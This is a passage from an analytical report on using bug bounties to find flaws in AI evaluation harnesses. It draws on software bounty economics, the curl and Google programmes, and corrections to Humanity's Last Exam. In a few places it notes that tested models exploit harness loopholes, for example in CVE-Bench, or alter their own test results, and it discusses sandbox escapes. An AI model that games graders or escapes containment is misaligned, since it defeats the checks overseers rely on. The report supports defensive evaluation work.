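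With a reward of $10,000, a lone hunter expects to receive 0.6 × 0.2 × $10,000, or $1,200, and to make a profit of $200. If a second hunter joins, each expects a profit of $80. If a third joined, each would expect to lose $24, so only two take part.

| Reward | Hunters who search | Chance that somebody finds the flaw, if it exists | Average number of duplicate finds, if it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
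| $5,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| $10,000 | 2 | 36% | 0.04 |
| $15,000 | 7 | 79% | 0.6 |
| $20,000 | 10 | 89% | 1.1 |

At $20,000, if the flaw exists, each hunter has a 20% chance of finding it, and ten hunters together have an 89% chance. But much of their work overlaps. On average, two of them find the flaw, and at most one gets paid. The last three hunters add only ten percentage points to the chance of success, even though each works as hard as the others.

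Hunters keep joining until the expected reward barely covers their effort, so the company also pays for duplicated work. With a $20,000 bounty, it pays out about $10,700 on average for $10,000 worth of searching.

A thorough search is not worthwhile for a reward below about $8,300, but a reward of $5,000 could still attract people who run a quick check for obvious mistakes. If the check costs $50 and has a 5% chance of finding something, it brings in $250 on average. A low reward therefore tends to attract shallow searches, and offering it for longer does not necessarily make them deeper.

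Real crowds are more varied than this. Some people search for reputation, and Ozment suggests crediting them publicly as part of the reward. Variety also helps a crowd find more flaws. Ozment notes that companies often receive many bug reports just after releasing a product, because customers use it in environments the testers had not anticipated. Ten hunters who all try the same few tricks would do much worse than the 89% in the table.

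### What silence shows

Schechter's lower bound would be exact if hunters always found any flaw that cost less than the reward. If they sometimes miss one, an unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Suppose 60 of 100 harnesses have a cheap exploit, and hunters have a 70% chance of finding each one. They find 42 and miss 18. The bounties on the 40 sound harnesses also go unclaimed, so 18 of the 58 harnesses with unclaimed bounties, or 31%, have an exploit. An unclaimed bounty therefore lowers the probability that a harness has a cheap exploit from 60% to 31%.

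If the hunters have a 20% chance, they miss 48 of the 60, and the probability falls only to 48 out of 88, or about 55%. The general formula is π(1 − d)/(1 − πd), where π is the probability beforehand and d is the chance that hunters would find and report the exploit. To lower the probability from 60% to 5%, hunters would have to succeed more than 96% of the time.

The same comparison works for the bounties in the table. If nobody claims the $5,000 bounty, the probability is still 60%, because nobody made a thorough search. It falls to 49% if the $10,000 bounty goes unclaimed, 24% for $15,000 and 14% for $20,000. In all four cases, the company could advertise that its bounty had gone unclaimed.

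The better a harness's reputation, the more the company has to offer for an unclaimed bounty to count as evidence that the harness is sound. If hunters think there is only a 10% chance of a flaw, the reward has to reach $50,000 before even one of them makes a thorough search.

As search methods improve, an unclaimed bounty also becomes weaker evidence that a harness is sound. The newsletter Resilient Cyber (2026) reports that AI-assisted tools helped fix more than 100 bugs in cURL, a widely used data-transfer program. Years of automated testing and several human audits had missed these bugs. Chauvin argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that serious flaws stayed abundant because finding them took so much skilled labour, and that AI now allows a much more thorough search. Microsoft's monthly security updates covered 169 flaws in April 2026 and 622 in July, according to WeLiveSecurity (2026).

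Better AI helps bounty hunters find flaws in an evaluation harness, but it also makes the models being tested better at exploiting them. If a bounty went unclaimed before the latest generation of models, a company should not rely on that as evidence that a test of those models is sound.

### Measuring the search

One way to estimate the chance d is to plant known flaws in the harness before the hunters start. If they find seven out of ten planted flaws, the estimate is 70%.

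Ten flaws give only a rough estimate, though. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%, so the 31% in the earlier example could be anything from 9% to 49%. Planted flaws also have to be about as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange because engineers can only plant the kinds of flaw they have thought of. If the planted flaws are too easy to find, the company will overestimate d and trust an unclaimed bounty too much.

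The company should pay for planted flaws as if they were real, since the hunters did the work, and remove them all before using the harness. It should also give a third party a sealed list of them in advance. Otherwise nobody could tell this exercise from Ozment's case of a company that reports its own planted bugs to reset the reward.

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, needs no planted flaws. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, gives an example in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*. If one catch from a pond has 41 frogs, a second has 62, and six frogs are in both, the pond holds an estimated 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424, frogs.

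Suppose two teams search the same harness separately. The first finds 30 flaws and the second finds 24, including 18 that the first also found. The second team therefore found 60% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, the total is 40 (24 ÷ 0.6). The teams have found 36 different flaws between them (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain.

This works only if the teams' discoveries are independent, meaning that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than one it missed. Discoveries tend not to be independent, because some flaws are easier to find than others and because hunters share tools and habits. Both increase the overlap, so the estimate of how many flaws remain is too low.

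The error can be large. Suppose there are really 60 flaws, 20 easy to find and 40 hard. Each team finds 90% of the easy ones. The first team finds 30% of the hard ones and the second finds 15%. On average, the first team finds 18 easy flaws and 12 hard ones, the second finds 18 and 6, and they have 18 flaws in common. These are the same counts as before, but now 24 flaws remain instead of four. A flaw that neither team could find would not affect the counts.

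In a paper on statistical models of vulnerability discovery, Ozment calls the assumption of independence a particular weakness of earlier work. Discoveries of harness flaws are probably far from independent. In CAISI's tests, several models found the same loopholes in CVE-Bench. A company could reduce the problem by choosing teams with different methods, or by estimating easy and hard flaws separately. Teams that deliberately divide up the harness cause the opposite error. Their findings overlap too little, so the estimate comes out too high.

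An ordinary bounty also suppresses the duplicate reports that capture–recapture needs. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, so a hunter who suspects that someone else has already reported it may not bother. Once the company fixes the flaw, nobody else can find it. To use the method, a company would have to give the teams identical frozen copies of the harness and pay for duplicates, at least during the measurement. In the example, it would pay twice for the 18 shared flaws because the estimate depends on them.

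### Are flaws sparse enough to remove?

Even a good count of the remaining flaws doesn't settle whether fixing them one at a time makes much difference. According to HackerOne, one repair is a real improvement to a program with six flaws, but nobody would notice it in a program with 6,000. Security experts have disagreed for years about which case is typical. According to *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), Dan Geer thinks flaws are scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them. Bruce Schneier considers them plentiful but unevenly spread, so removing the easy ones still helps a lot. The paper argues that deployed modern software always has more flaws.

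In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for evidence that finding flaws depletes the supply, in which case the rate of discovery in any one release should fall over time. He examined four operating-system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no clear decline in any. He also pooled 1,391 flaws in a way he knew would exaggerate any decline. Even then, it took about two and a half years to find half of them, and he could not rule out zero depletion.

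If that were true of a harness, a bounty would raise the cost to break only slightly, because after each repair the next flaw would be about as easy to find as the last. But Rescorla assumes that people find flaws in random order. If they find the easy ones first, repairs remove the flaws that an attacker is most likely to find. Anderson and Moore cite later work by Ozment on the operating system FreeBSD, which found that independent searchers were likely to rediscover many of the same flaws.

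Rescorla also objects to disclosure. Publishing a flaw helps criminals attack everyone who has not yet installed the fix, and he finds that this harm can outweigh the benefit. A private harness mostly avoids this problem because the company can repair its only copy without telling anyone, and Rescorla accepts that private fixes change the balance of harm and benefit. A public benchmark is closer to the case he had in mind, since other teams may keep using the old version long after someone publishes an exploit.

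Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) answered Rescorla with better data. His database often omitted the old versions that contained a flaw, so they traced each flaw in the operating system OpenBSD through the source code to the release that introduced it. Over seven and a half years, reports of flaws already present in one 1998 release fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline.

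The OpenBSD study had no measure of how hard people were looking, so part of the decline in reported vulnerabilities could reflect waning interest. An unclaimed bounty could likewise reflect a lack of interest rather than a lack of flaws. OpenBSD's developers also gave security an unusually high priority, which is why it was chosen, and less careful projects may not improve as much.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the web browser Firefox. Both became more secure with age, but newer code was not necessarily safer than older code. Evaluation harnesses rarely age like this, because developers keep adding tasks and replace whole benchmarks once models score too well on them.

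Even in OpenBSD, half of the old flaws that people eventually reported took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability-growth models, which engineers use to predict future failures from past ones, and only one fitted acceptably. That model estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end of the study, which would leave about 40 undiscovered. The expected rate of reports had fallen from one every 20 days to one every 42.

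In that model, the discovery rate eventually falls only in inverse proportion to the time spent searching, because people tend to find the easier flaws first. If the curve continued, halving the rate again would take about another 14 years. Even without that model, if hunters search for 1,000 hours and find nothing, the true rate could still be one flaw every 333 hours, since at that rate they would find nothing about 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is ten times lower would take ten times as much searching.

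Errata Security's 2016 blog post *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Flaws are sparse within one heavily studied program, such as the Chrome browser, and removing them helps. But the world contains an enormous amount of code, and it changes quickly. On this view, a bounty should work best on a small piece of code that many people attack and few people change.

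A shared grader of a few hundred lines could meet that description. The tests for 500 coding tasks are less promising, because each task can have its own mistakes and fixing one doesn't fix the others. A sandbox depends on an operating system and networking software that are far larger than the harness, so an unclaimed bounty on containment would be as informative as one on the grader only after much more searching.

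Where flaws are dense, the company can still learn from each report. Gaynor argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that the point of finding a vulnerability is to reveal a gap in a developer's tools and abstractions, and that fixing the individual bug matters less. If a hunter shows that a submission can alter its own test results, the company could block that one method, or it could move the grading to a separate machine that the submission cannot reach, which would also prevent many similar exploits.

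## What software bug bounties have paid and found

In 2025, Google paid more than $17 million to over 700 outside researchers who reported flaws in its products, over 40% more than it paid in 2024. Payout records like these show fairly well what companies pay for a flaw and how bounty hunters respond to higher rewards, but they contain much less about unpaid work and nothing about unreported flaws.

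### Bounties against salaries

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that over three years Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in its Chrome browser, an average of about $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox, an average of about $3,000 each. Mozilla paid a fixed sum per flaw, while Google usually paid little but offered a small chance of a large reward. That may not be why Google paid less per flaw, because the browsers differ in other ways. Bounty hunters reported 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

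Finifter and colleagues considered both programmes good value compared with hiring. According to their figures, quoted in Network Computing, rewards cost an average of $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, while a developer on a browser security team would cost about $500 a day, assuming a $100,000 salary and 50% in overheads. That one developer would have had to find 167 flaws a year to match the Chrome bounty and 63 to match the Firefox bounty.

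This comparison counts only the rewards. It leaves out the work of staff at Google and Mozilla, who still had to reproduce the reports, reject the bad ones and fix the flaws. A salaried researcher could do some of that work in addition to searching for flaws. The comparison also leaves out the hunters' time. Most people who received a reward received only one, and hunting did not typically pay as well as a full-time job. A hunter who spent 40 hours earning the average Chrome reward would have made about $29 an hour, and hunters who found nothing earned nothing. Many hunters seem to accept less than their time is worth, perhaps because they want practice or a reputation, which is part of why bounties are cheap.

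The US Defense Department announced its first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, in March 2016 (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, 2016). It let vetted hackers attack several of its public websites for a few weeks. More than 1,400 people registered, about 250 submitted at least one report, and the department accepted 138 flaws as valid and new. The program cost about $150,000, roughly half of which went to the hackers. Ash Carter, then the defence secretary, said that hiring an outside firm to do a similar job would have cost more than $1 million.

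On these figures, the department paid about $1,090 per flaw and saved at least 85%. But Carter's $1 million was an estimate, and no contractor examined the same websites for comparison. Unlike a bounty, a contractor's review would also normally produce a record of the methods used and the parts examined, including those where no flaws were found. For a company that wants assurance, that record could be more useful than a few extra flaws.

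The saving also depends on unpaid labour. If the 250 people who sent reports each spent 20 hours on them, and their time was worth $50 an hour, they did $250,000 worth of work for about $75,000. A famous target can attract that much unpaid work, but a grader for a coding test probably could not.

### What a higher reward buys

Raising rewards brings in only slightly more reports. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used data from the bounty platform HackerOne to estimate the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in valid reports divided by the percentage change in reward. The median elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling the reward brings in 10% to 20% more valid reports. They also found that bounties were practical for companies of all sizes, although companies in some industries received fewer reports than otherwise similar companies elsewhere.

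Low elasticity makes extra flaws expensive, because the company pays the higher price to everyone, including people who would have reported for less. Suppose a programme buys 100 flaws a year at $1,000 each. With an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the reward raises the number of flaws to 120 and the bill from $100,000 to $240,000, so the 20 extra flaws cost $7,000 each. With an elasticity of 0.1, the programme gets only ten extra flaws, at $12,000 each.

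The average hides a large difference between kinds of flaw. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward in its main bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 for flaws in its most sensitive systems, and left rewards for the least sensitive ones unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The number of distinct flaws Google received rose from about 37 a month to about 50. The average reward rose by a much larger percentage, so the elasticity of flaws received with respect to reward was only 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.45).

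For flaws in the most sensitive systems, the elasticity was 7.24. Google went from receiving one such flaw every three months to more than three a month, while the average reward for them rose from about $7,400 to $16,600. The extra flaws cost about $17,600 each, only slightly more than the new average reward, because Google had been buying so few before. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good also rose from 1.5 to 5.7 a month.

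The 7.24 figure is very rough, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 32.4, because it is based on about six flaws before the change and 20 after it. Google also opened a separate bounty for its cloud products that October, which may have attracted hunters regardless of the reward. Still, Google's bounties with unchanged reward tables had no significant increase over the same period, and the rise in top-tier flaws was unlikely to be due to chance.

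Elasticity was low, at 0.26, for flaws that Google rated high or critical in severity. A flaw's tier depends on which system it affects, and its severity on how damaging the attack is. The new rewards may mainly have changed where people looked. Existing hunters found more top-tier flaws than before, and a small group of very productive newcomers joined them. The total number of newcomers did not noticeably rise, and most never found a valid flaw.

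A company running a harness bounty should therefore probably keep ordinary rewards modest and pay much more for flaws in the few graders that matter most. But some of Google's gain may have come at other companies' expense, since no other large programme raised its rewards in the same period. If every AI company offered more for grader exploits, each would probably gain less than Google did.

### New hunters and old programmes

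A company can also try to attract more hunters. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that the number of flaws discovered rose slightly faster than the number of hunters. It scaled as the number of hunters to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters would discover about 2.1 times as many flaws. Some of this correlation may arise because products with many flaws attract more hunters. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra hunters only duplicate each other's work.

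Individual hunters run out of ideas much sooner than the crowd does. Maillart and colleagues found that a hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme fell faster than the rewards for later flaws rose, so moving to a different programme was usually the better choice. They explain this with an older theory of software testing, in which each tester has particular skills and habits that expose some flaws and miss others. A hunter who has found the flaws those skills can expose in one product can use the same skills on another.

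Programmes therefore receive most of their reports early. Across the 35 programmes, the rate of discovery typically fell as time to the power −0.4. At that rate, a bounty that receives 20 valid reports in its first week would receive about eight in its tenth week and three in its hundredth. There were exceptions such as Twitter's programme, which found flaws at an almost constant rate. New programmes also drew hunters away from existing ones. In the simplest version of the researchers' regression, each new launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month for every existing programme.

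In a 2015 study of HackerOne and Wooyun, a Chinese platform, Zhao, Grossklags and Liu found similar declines in reports at many organisations, although those that paid more tended to receive more reports. This link between pay and reports is compatible with the low elasticities, since companies that pay well may also have better-known products or more code to attack.

Maillart and colleagues advise companies to recruit new hunters instead of trying to keep the successful ones, and to publicise major product changes, which are likely to introduce new flaws. AI companies would have many such occasions because their harnesses change often. A short, well-publicised bounty on each new harness may find more flaws than a permanent one that hunters have forgotten.

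Their data come from programmes that chose to publish their rewards. Another 45 public programmes on HackerOne did not give the details, and the number of private ones was unknown. Companies have a reason to keep embarrassing results private, so published figures may make bounties look more successful than they are. Google's study has a related weakness, since the researchers worked at Google and used its private data.

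### Do outsiders find what staff miss?

A bounty would add little if hunters found only bugs that the company's own staff were about to find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined 25,358 security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders made 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

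The flaws that outsiders and staff found differed significantly in type, severity, affected component, programming language and release. In Chromium, staff most often reported code that read or wrote beyond the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory after releasing it. Outsiders also concentrated on the versions that ordinary users run, which accounted for 79% of their Chromium reports and 50% of the staff's.

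Some of the difference may come from tools and access. Staff can continuously run automated tests on unreleased code, so they catch some flaws before outsiders have a reason to look. If a company gave hunters the same tools, the two groups might find more similar flaws. This hardly matters to a company deciding whether to run a bounty, because finding the extra flaws is useful whatever the reason staff missed them.

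The value of a report also depends on whether an attacker would have found the flaw. Atefi and colleagues estimated this from rediscoveries, in which a second person reports a flaw before or after its repair. In released versions, a second person reported 8.6% of the Chromium flaws and 9.3% of the Firefox ones. Many rediscoveries came within days of the first report. The rate then fell quickly and levelled off, which suggests that a limited number of flaws are easy to find and a larger number could stay hidden for a long time. Because attackers do not file reports, the chance that one finds a given flaw may be higher than 9%.

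Attackers also seem to choose different flaws from hunters. The researchers could identify only 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. Of the exploited Chromium flaws, 71% had high severity, compared with 45% of those that outsiders reported. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited the XPConnect component, which hunters seldom reported on. These differences are tentative because there are so few cases, and flaws that attackers have kept secret appear in no database.

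AI companies can make this comparison more easily because they have transcripts from the models they test. They can check whether hunters report the flaws that models use. If models keep exploiting a kind of flaw that no hunter has reported, the company is paying for the wrong kind of search.

### The price of a sandbox escape

Faults similar to containment faults also occur in ordinary software. A web browser runs strangers' code in a sandbox. Cloud companies run their customers' programs in virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical machine but should not be able to reach it or each other. Companies pay far more for an escape from a browser sandbox or virtual machine than for an ordinary flaw.

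Google (2024) launched a bounty for KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, with a top reward of $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine. Smaller rewards included $100,000 for writing to any part of the host's memory and $20,000 for making the host crash or stop responding. In August 2025, Google paid a researcher known as Micky $250,000 for a flaw that allowed an escape from Chrome's sandbox (Paganini, 2025, *Chrome sandbox escape nets security researcher $250,000 reward*). SecurityWeek reported that the 2024 rewards for basic reports of memory faults in Chrome ranged from $7,000 to $25,000.

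At the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in May 2026, the organisers awarded $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws, an average of about $27,600 (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026). The largest awards included those for an escape from the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser and an exploit for VMware ESX, a program that runs virtual machines (SecurityWeek, *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026).

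| Target | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Full escape from a KVM virtual machine | $250,000 | Offered from June 2024 |
| Chrome sandbox escape | $250,000 | Paid in August 2025 |
| VMware ESX exploit | $200,000 | Paid at a contest in May 2026 |
| Edge sandbox escape | $175,000 | Paid at a contest in May 2026 |
| Linux kernel exploit | $40,000 | Paid at a contest for cloud software |

Few people can do this work, and two teams won about 58% of the money in Berlin. The biggest single prize at the cloud contest was for the Linux kernel exploit. SecurityWeek reported that contestants there also tried to break vLLM and Ollama, two programs for running language models, and failed within the time allowed. That is weak evidence that the programs are secure, since the time was short and the contestants may have prepared better for other targets.

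A harness owner probably does not have to match these prices. Someone who finds an escape from KVM can sell it to Google, and the fix benefits everyone who uses KVM, including AI companies. A harness bounty is more useful for finding mistakes in how a company set up its own sandbox, such as access to a network the model should not be able to reach. No other legitimate buyer wants those, and finding them may take much less skill than breaking KVM. But a company that wants outsiders to test the whole sandbox, including the underlying software, should expect to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a success.

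### Rewards as a share of the money at risk

Cryptocurrency projects often tie the reward to the possible loss. Many of them keep customers' money in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer funds automatically, so a hunter can often see how much a thief could take. Immunefi, a bounty platform for these projects, recommends offering 10% of the funds at risk for the most serious flaws, usually up to a fixed maximum. In 2022, Wormhole, which moves assets between blockchains, paid $10 million for one report, and the blockchain network Aurora paid $6 million for another.

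An AI company could copy this rule for its harness, but it would have to estimate the potential loss because no public ledger records it. If that loss were $20 million, a 10% reward for a single exploit would be $2 million. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the recommended budget for all of the company's security is $900,000, less than half that amount.

The rule makes more sense for cryptocurrency, where the reward has to compete with the chance to steal the money. Somebody who knows how to fool a grader usually can't make $20 million from it, so a much smaller reward should be enough. Bounties for evaluation flaws should still pay according to consequences. An exploit that works on every task in a safety test should earn far more than one that adds a point to a coding score, even if both took the same effort to find.

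### How AI changed the reports

Most of these studies describe a market in which people searched for flaws largely by hand. That market had changed a great deal by late 2026, and the best-documented case is the data-transfer program curl. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, recounts the history in a series of posts that includes *The pressure*. The project began paying bounties through HackerOne in April 2019 and had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by the time the program ended. A charitable fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, covered the rewards, so the main burden on curl was the time its developers spent on the reports.

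In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, as people sent in many plausible but worthless reports written with AI. According to LWN, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned people, who could open new accounts the next day, and shamed them publicly, which helped, but not enough. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

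The project could not simply ignore the bad reports, because checking them was expensive. As a rough estimate, suppose each report takes two hours to check and a developer's time costs $75 an hour. If 15% of reports are confirmed, finding one real vulnerability costs about $1,000 in developer time, slightly less than curl's average reward of about $1,150. If only 5% are confirmed, it costs $3,000. Payout records leave out this cost, which can easily exceed the payouts.

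Stenberg suspected that the money was a large part of the problem. But according to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no comparable rise in reports. Perhaps curl drew more reports because it was better known. The flood of reports subsided when the rewards ended, but curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to another site at the same time, so it is hard to say which change caused the drop.

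In March, curl returned to HackerOne without bringing back the rewards. The number of reports soon doubled again, but this time most of them were good. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the confirmation rate was back at about 15% or 16%, although nearly every report now showed signs of AI assistance. Developers of many other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Wireshark, told him that they had seen the same trend. Better AI tools are probably the cause, since removing the rewards cannot explain improvements across so many projects.

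By about May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. At a confirmation rate of 15%, that is at least 55 real vulnerabilities a year, whereas the bounty had produced 87 in almost seven years. The unpaid programme, with good AI tools, was finding flaws several times as fast as the paid one had without them, which fits the evidence that money has a limited effect on supply. The same may not hold for a private harness. People who find a flaw in curl receive public credit for improving software on billions of devices, and anyone can download the code. Few people would have heard of an AI company's grader, and nobody could attack it until the company gave them a copy.

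Good reports also exhausted the developers, who have to verify, assess and repair each flaw and write a public notice. In July 2026 the project accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts. Since 26 October it has asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, where others can help to assess them. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts before it, Stenberg presents this as a way for overloaded developers to cope, and accepts that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws.

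AI companies and security firms have also searched curl directly. Before May 2026, several AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes within about ten months. That month, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's developers accepted only one, as low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. In September, however, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. The flaw could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

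*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan that produced 45 findings. The developers accepted only five as vulnerabilities, but another 36 were ordinary bugs. A low confirmation rate therefore doesn't show whether the rejected reports were useful. Most of the reports curl rejected in 2025 wasted the developers' time, while most of the rejected findings from this scan pointed to something that needed repair. A harness bounty could similarly bring in many reports of broken test questions and only a few working exploits.

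A company can run such tools on its own harness, paying only for computing time and staff to check the results. Doing this before opening a bounty would make sense. Otherwise, the company would pay outsiders for flaws that the tools would have found more cheaply, and many hunters would report the same flaws.

Google has far more staff than curl, but it has also had to cut back its open-source bounty, which had paid from $100 to $31,337 per flaw. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product flaws. Google blamed a large rise in automated submissions and described the vast majority as invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It still accepts reports of attacks on the supply chain (the process that builds and distributes the software) and plans to announce a redesign in early 2027. In March, Google had complained about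 reports of imaginary and trivial bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

Google was receiving mostly invalid reports months after curl's had become mostly good. This may be because Google was still paying for them. When AI can produce a report with almost no effort, even a small chance of $100 makes it worth sending, and someone else has to check it. But Google's programme also covered many projects of varying importance, and its reviewers may have judged validity more strictly. Two programmes are too few to show why the reports differed.

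In 2026 Google also reduced rewards for Chrome and raised its highest ones for Android, giving priority to flaws that are harder for AI tools to detect. SecurityWeek reported that the maximum for an attack on the security chip in Pixel phones rose from $1 million to $1.5 million, if the attack needs no action by the user and the attacker keeps control afterwards. Google now strongly encourages hunters to include a proposed fix when they report most Android flaws. It has also narrowed its focus on Linux kernel flaws to components it maintains, unless the hunter can prove that the flaw is exploitable on Android or a Google device.

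These changes move some of the checking from the company to the hunter. Google's KVM bounty goes further, because a successful attacker obtains a flag, a piece of secret data that proves the attack worked. This guards against convincing AI-written reports of escapes that never happened, since AI cannot produce the flag without breaking in.

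## Bounties that paid outsiders to find faults in tests and papers

Since 2024, four programmes have offered outsiders money for faults in a benchmark's questions, gaps in a model's documentation, examples of AI misbehaviour and mistakes in published science. Errors in a test question or research paper are harder to prove than a break-in to a virtual machine, which a hunter can prove immediately by capturing a flag, because someone with the right expertise has to confirm them. None of the programmes paid for a scoring or containment fault in an AI evaluation harness, but their organisers had to solve some of the problems that a harness bounty would face.

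### How bad questions got into Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of very hard academic questions for AI models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, collected them from nearly 1,000 experts. Prizes totalling $500,000 attracted contributors, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500 (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). A question reached human reviewers only if several leading models failed to answer it. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed this screening.

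This filter selects bad questions as well as hard ones, because a model that answers correctly is still marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer that no model matched. All 3,500 would have passed the filter and made up 27% of the questions that went to reviewers.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they did not have to check a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, later examined the chemistry and biology questions and blamed the errors it found on the incentive to stump models. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes FutureHouse's analysis. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer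 was oganesson. Only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, all made in laboratories, and theory predicts that it would be a solid.

### The bounty on the questions

The organisers opened a bounty in February 2025, the month after the exam's release, and closed it on 21 March. Under Scale AI's published terms, people could be paid for reporting major errors that affected the validity of a question or its answer, but not for minor typos. If several people reported the same error, only the first could be paid. Everyone had to submit reports through a private form, and anyone who posted a question or an error publicly would be disqualified.

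Scale AI and CAIS alone decided whether a report was valid, how serious it was and how much to pay for it. They did not guarantee a reward for any report, however serious, and could revoke a reward at any time. They promised a public list of the errors under review and those that had earned a bounty.

Some of this secrecy makes sense, because online discussion of a question and its answer can end up in a model's training data and spoil the question. But the rule also stopped experts from settling doubtful answers as they normally would, by arguing about them in public. And hunters who did not know the reward could not judge whether a question was worth hours of research.

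The bounty covered only faults in individual exam items. Another AI model graded the exam by comparing each response with the official answer, and the organisers did not ask anyone to try to fool this grader.

According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the organisers then removed every error that hunters had correctly flagged. They also removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web, and replaced some of the removed questions from a backup pool. On 3 April they finalised the public set at 2,500 questions, down from 2,700, and reported that models scored about as well as before. Neither of Scale AI's notices gives the number of reports or the sum paid. The drop of 200 is not a count of the errors the bounty caught, because it includes searchable questions and excludes those that were replaced.

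### What later checks found

Three later checks produced very different error rates, partly because they measured different things.

| Who checked | Questions checked | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research directly conflicts with the answer | 29% (± 3.7 points) |
| The exam's organisers | A biology, chemistry and health subset | Expert reviewers disagreed with the question or answer | About 18% |
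| The exam's organisers | The same subset | At least one expert disagreed | 25% |
| HLE-Verified | All 2,500 | Any part needed revision or remained in doubt | 73% |

The organisers ran their check in response to FutureHouse's. They described 18% as a rate of expert disagreement, not of error, and argued that it was normal for very difficult tests. They attributed part of the gap between the two results to the rule for flagging a question. Their own figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. The two sides may therefore have doubted much the same questions but used different thresholds for flagging them.

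The 73% comes from Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*. Their team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had outside experts examine every question, its official answer and its worked solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, to flag answers that might be wrong. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions were to the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and "uncertain" often meant that the team lacked the expertise to decide. The share of questions that could give a wrong score must therefore be well below 73%.

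Their test results allow a better estimate of the share of questions that changed. Correcting the exam raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 9.95 percentage points on all text-only questions, and by 38.04 points on those with a new wording or official answer. Apart from chance variation, a correction can raise the score only on questions that changed, so they must make up about 26% of the set (9.95 ÷ 38.04). The results for four other models give the same figure to within half a point, and those for the remaining two give 24% and 29%.

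That figure is close to FutureHouse's 29%, although it covers all subjects. It could be too low, because some of the uncertain questions are probably wrong too. It could also be too high as a measure of wrong answers, because some revisions only fixed notation. Human experts made the final decisions, but AI models suggested some of the repairs, which may have made the new answers more like those that models tend to give.

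The faults lowered every model's score, but no model overtook another after the corrections. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first of the seven models before and after, and Grok 4.1 came last. Some gaps did change, such as Claude Opus 4.5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2, which fell from 5.1 points to 2.4. A customer could still have used the faulty exam to pick the best model, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know how much a model could do. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 33% on the original questions and 43% on the corrected ones.

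### What a short bounty can clean

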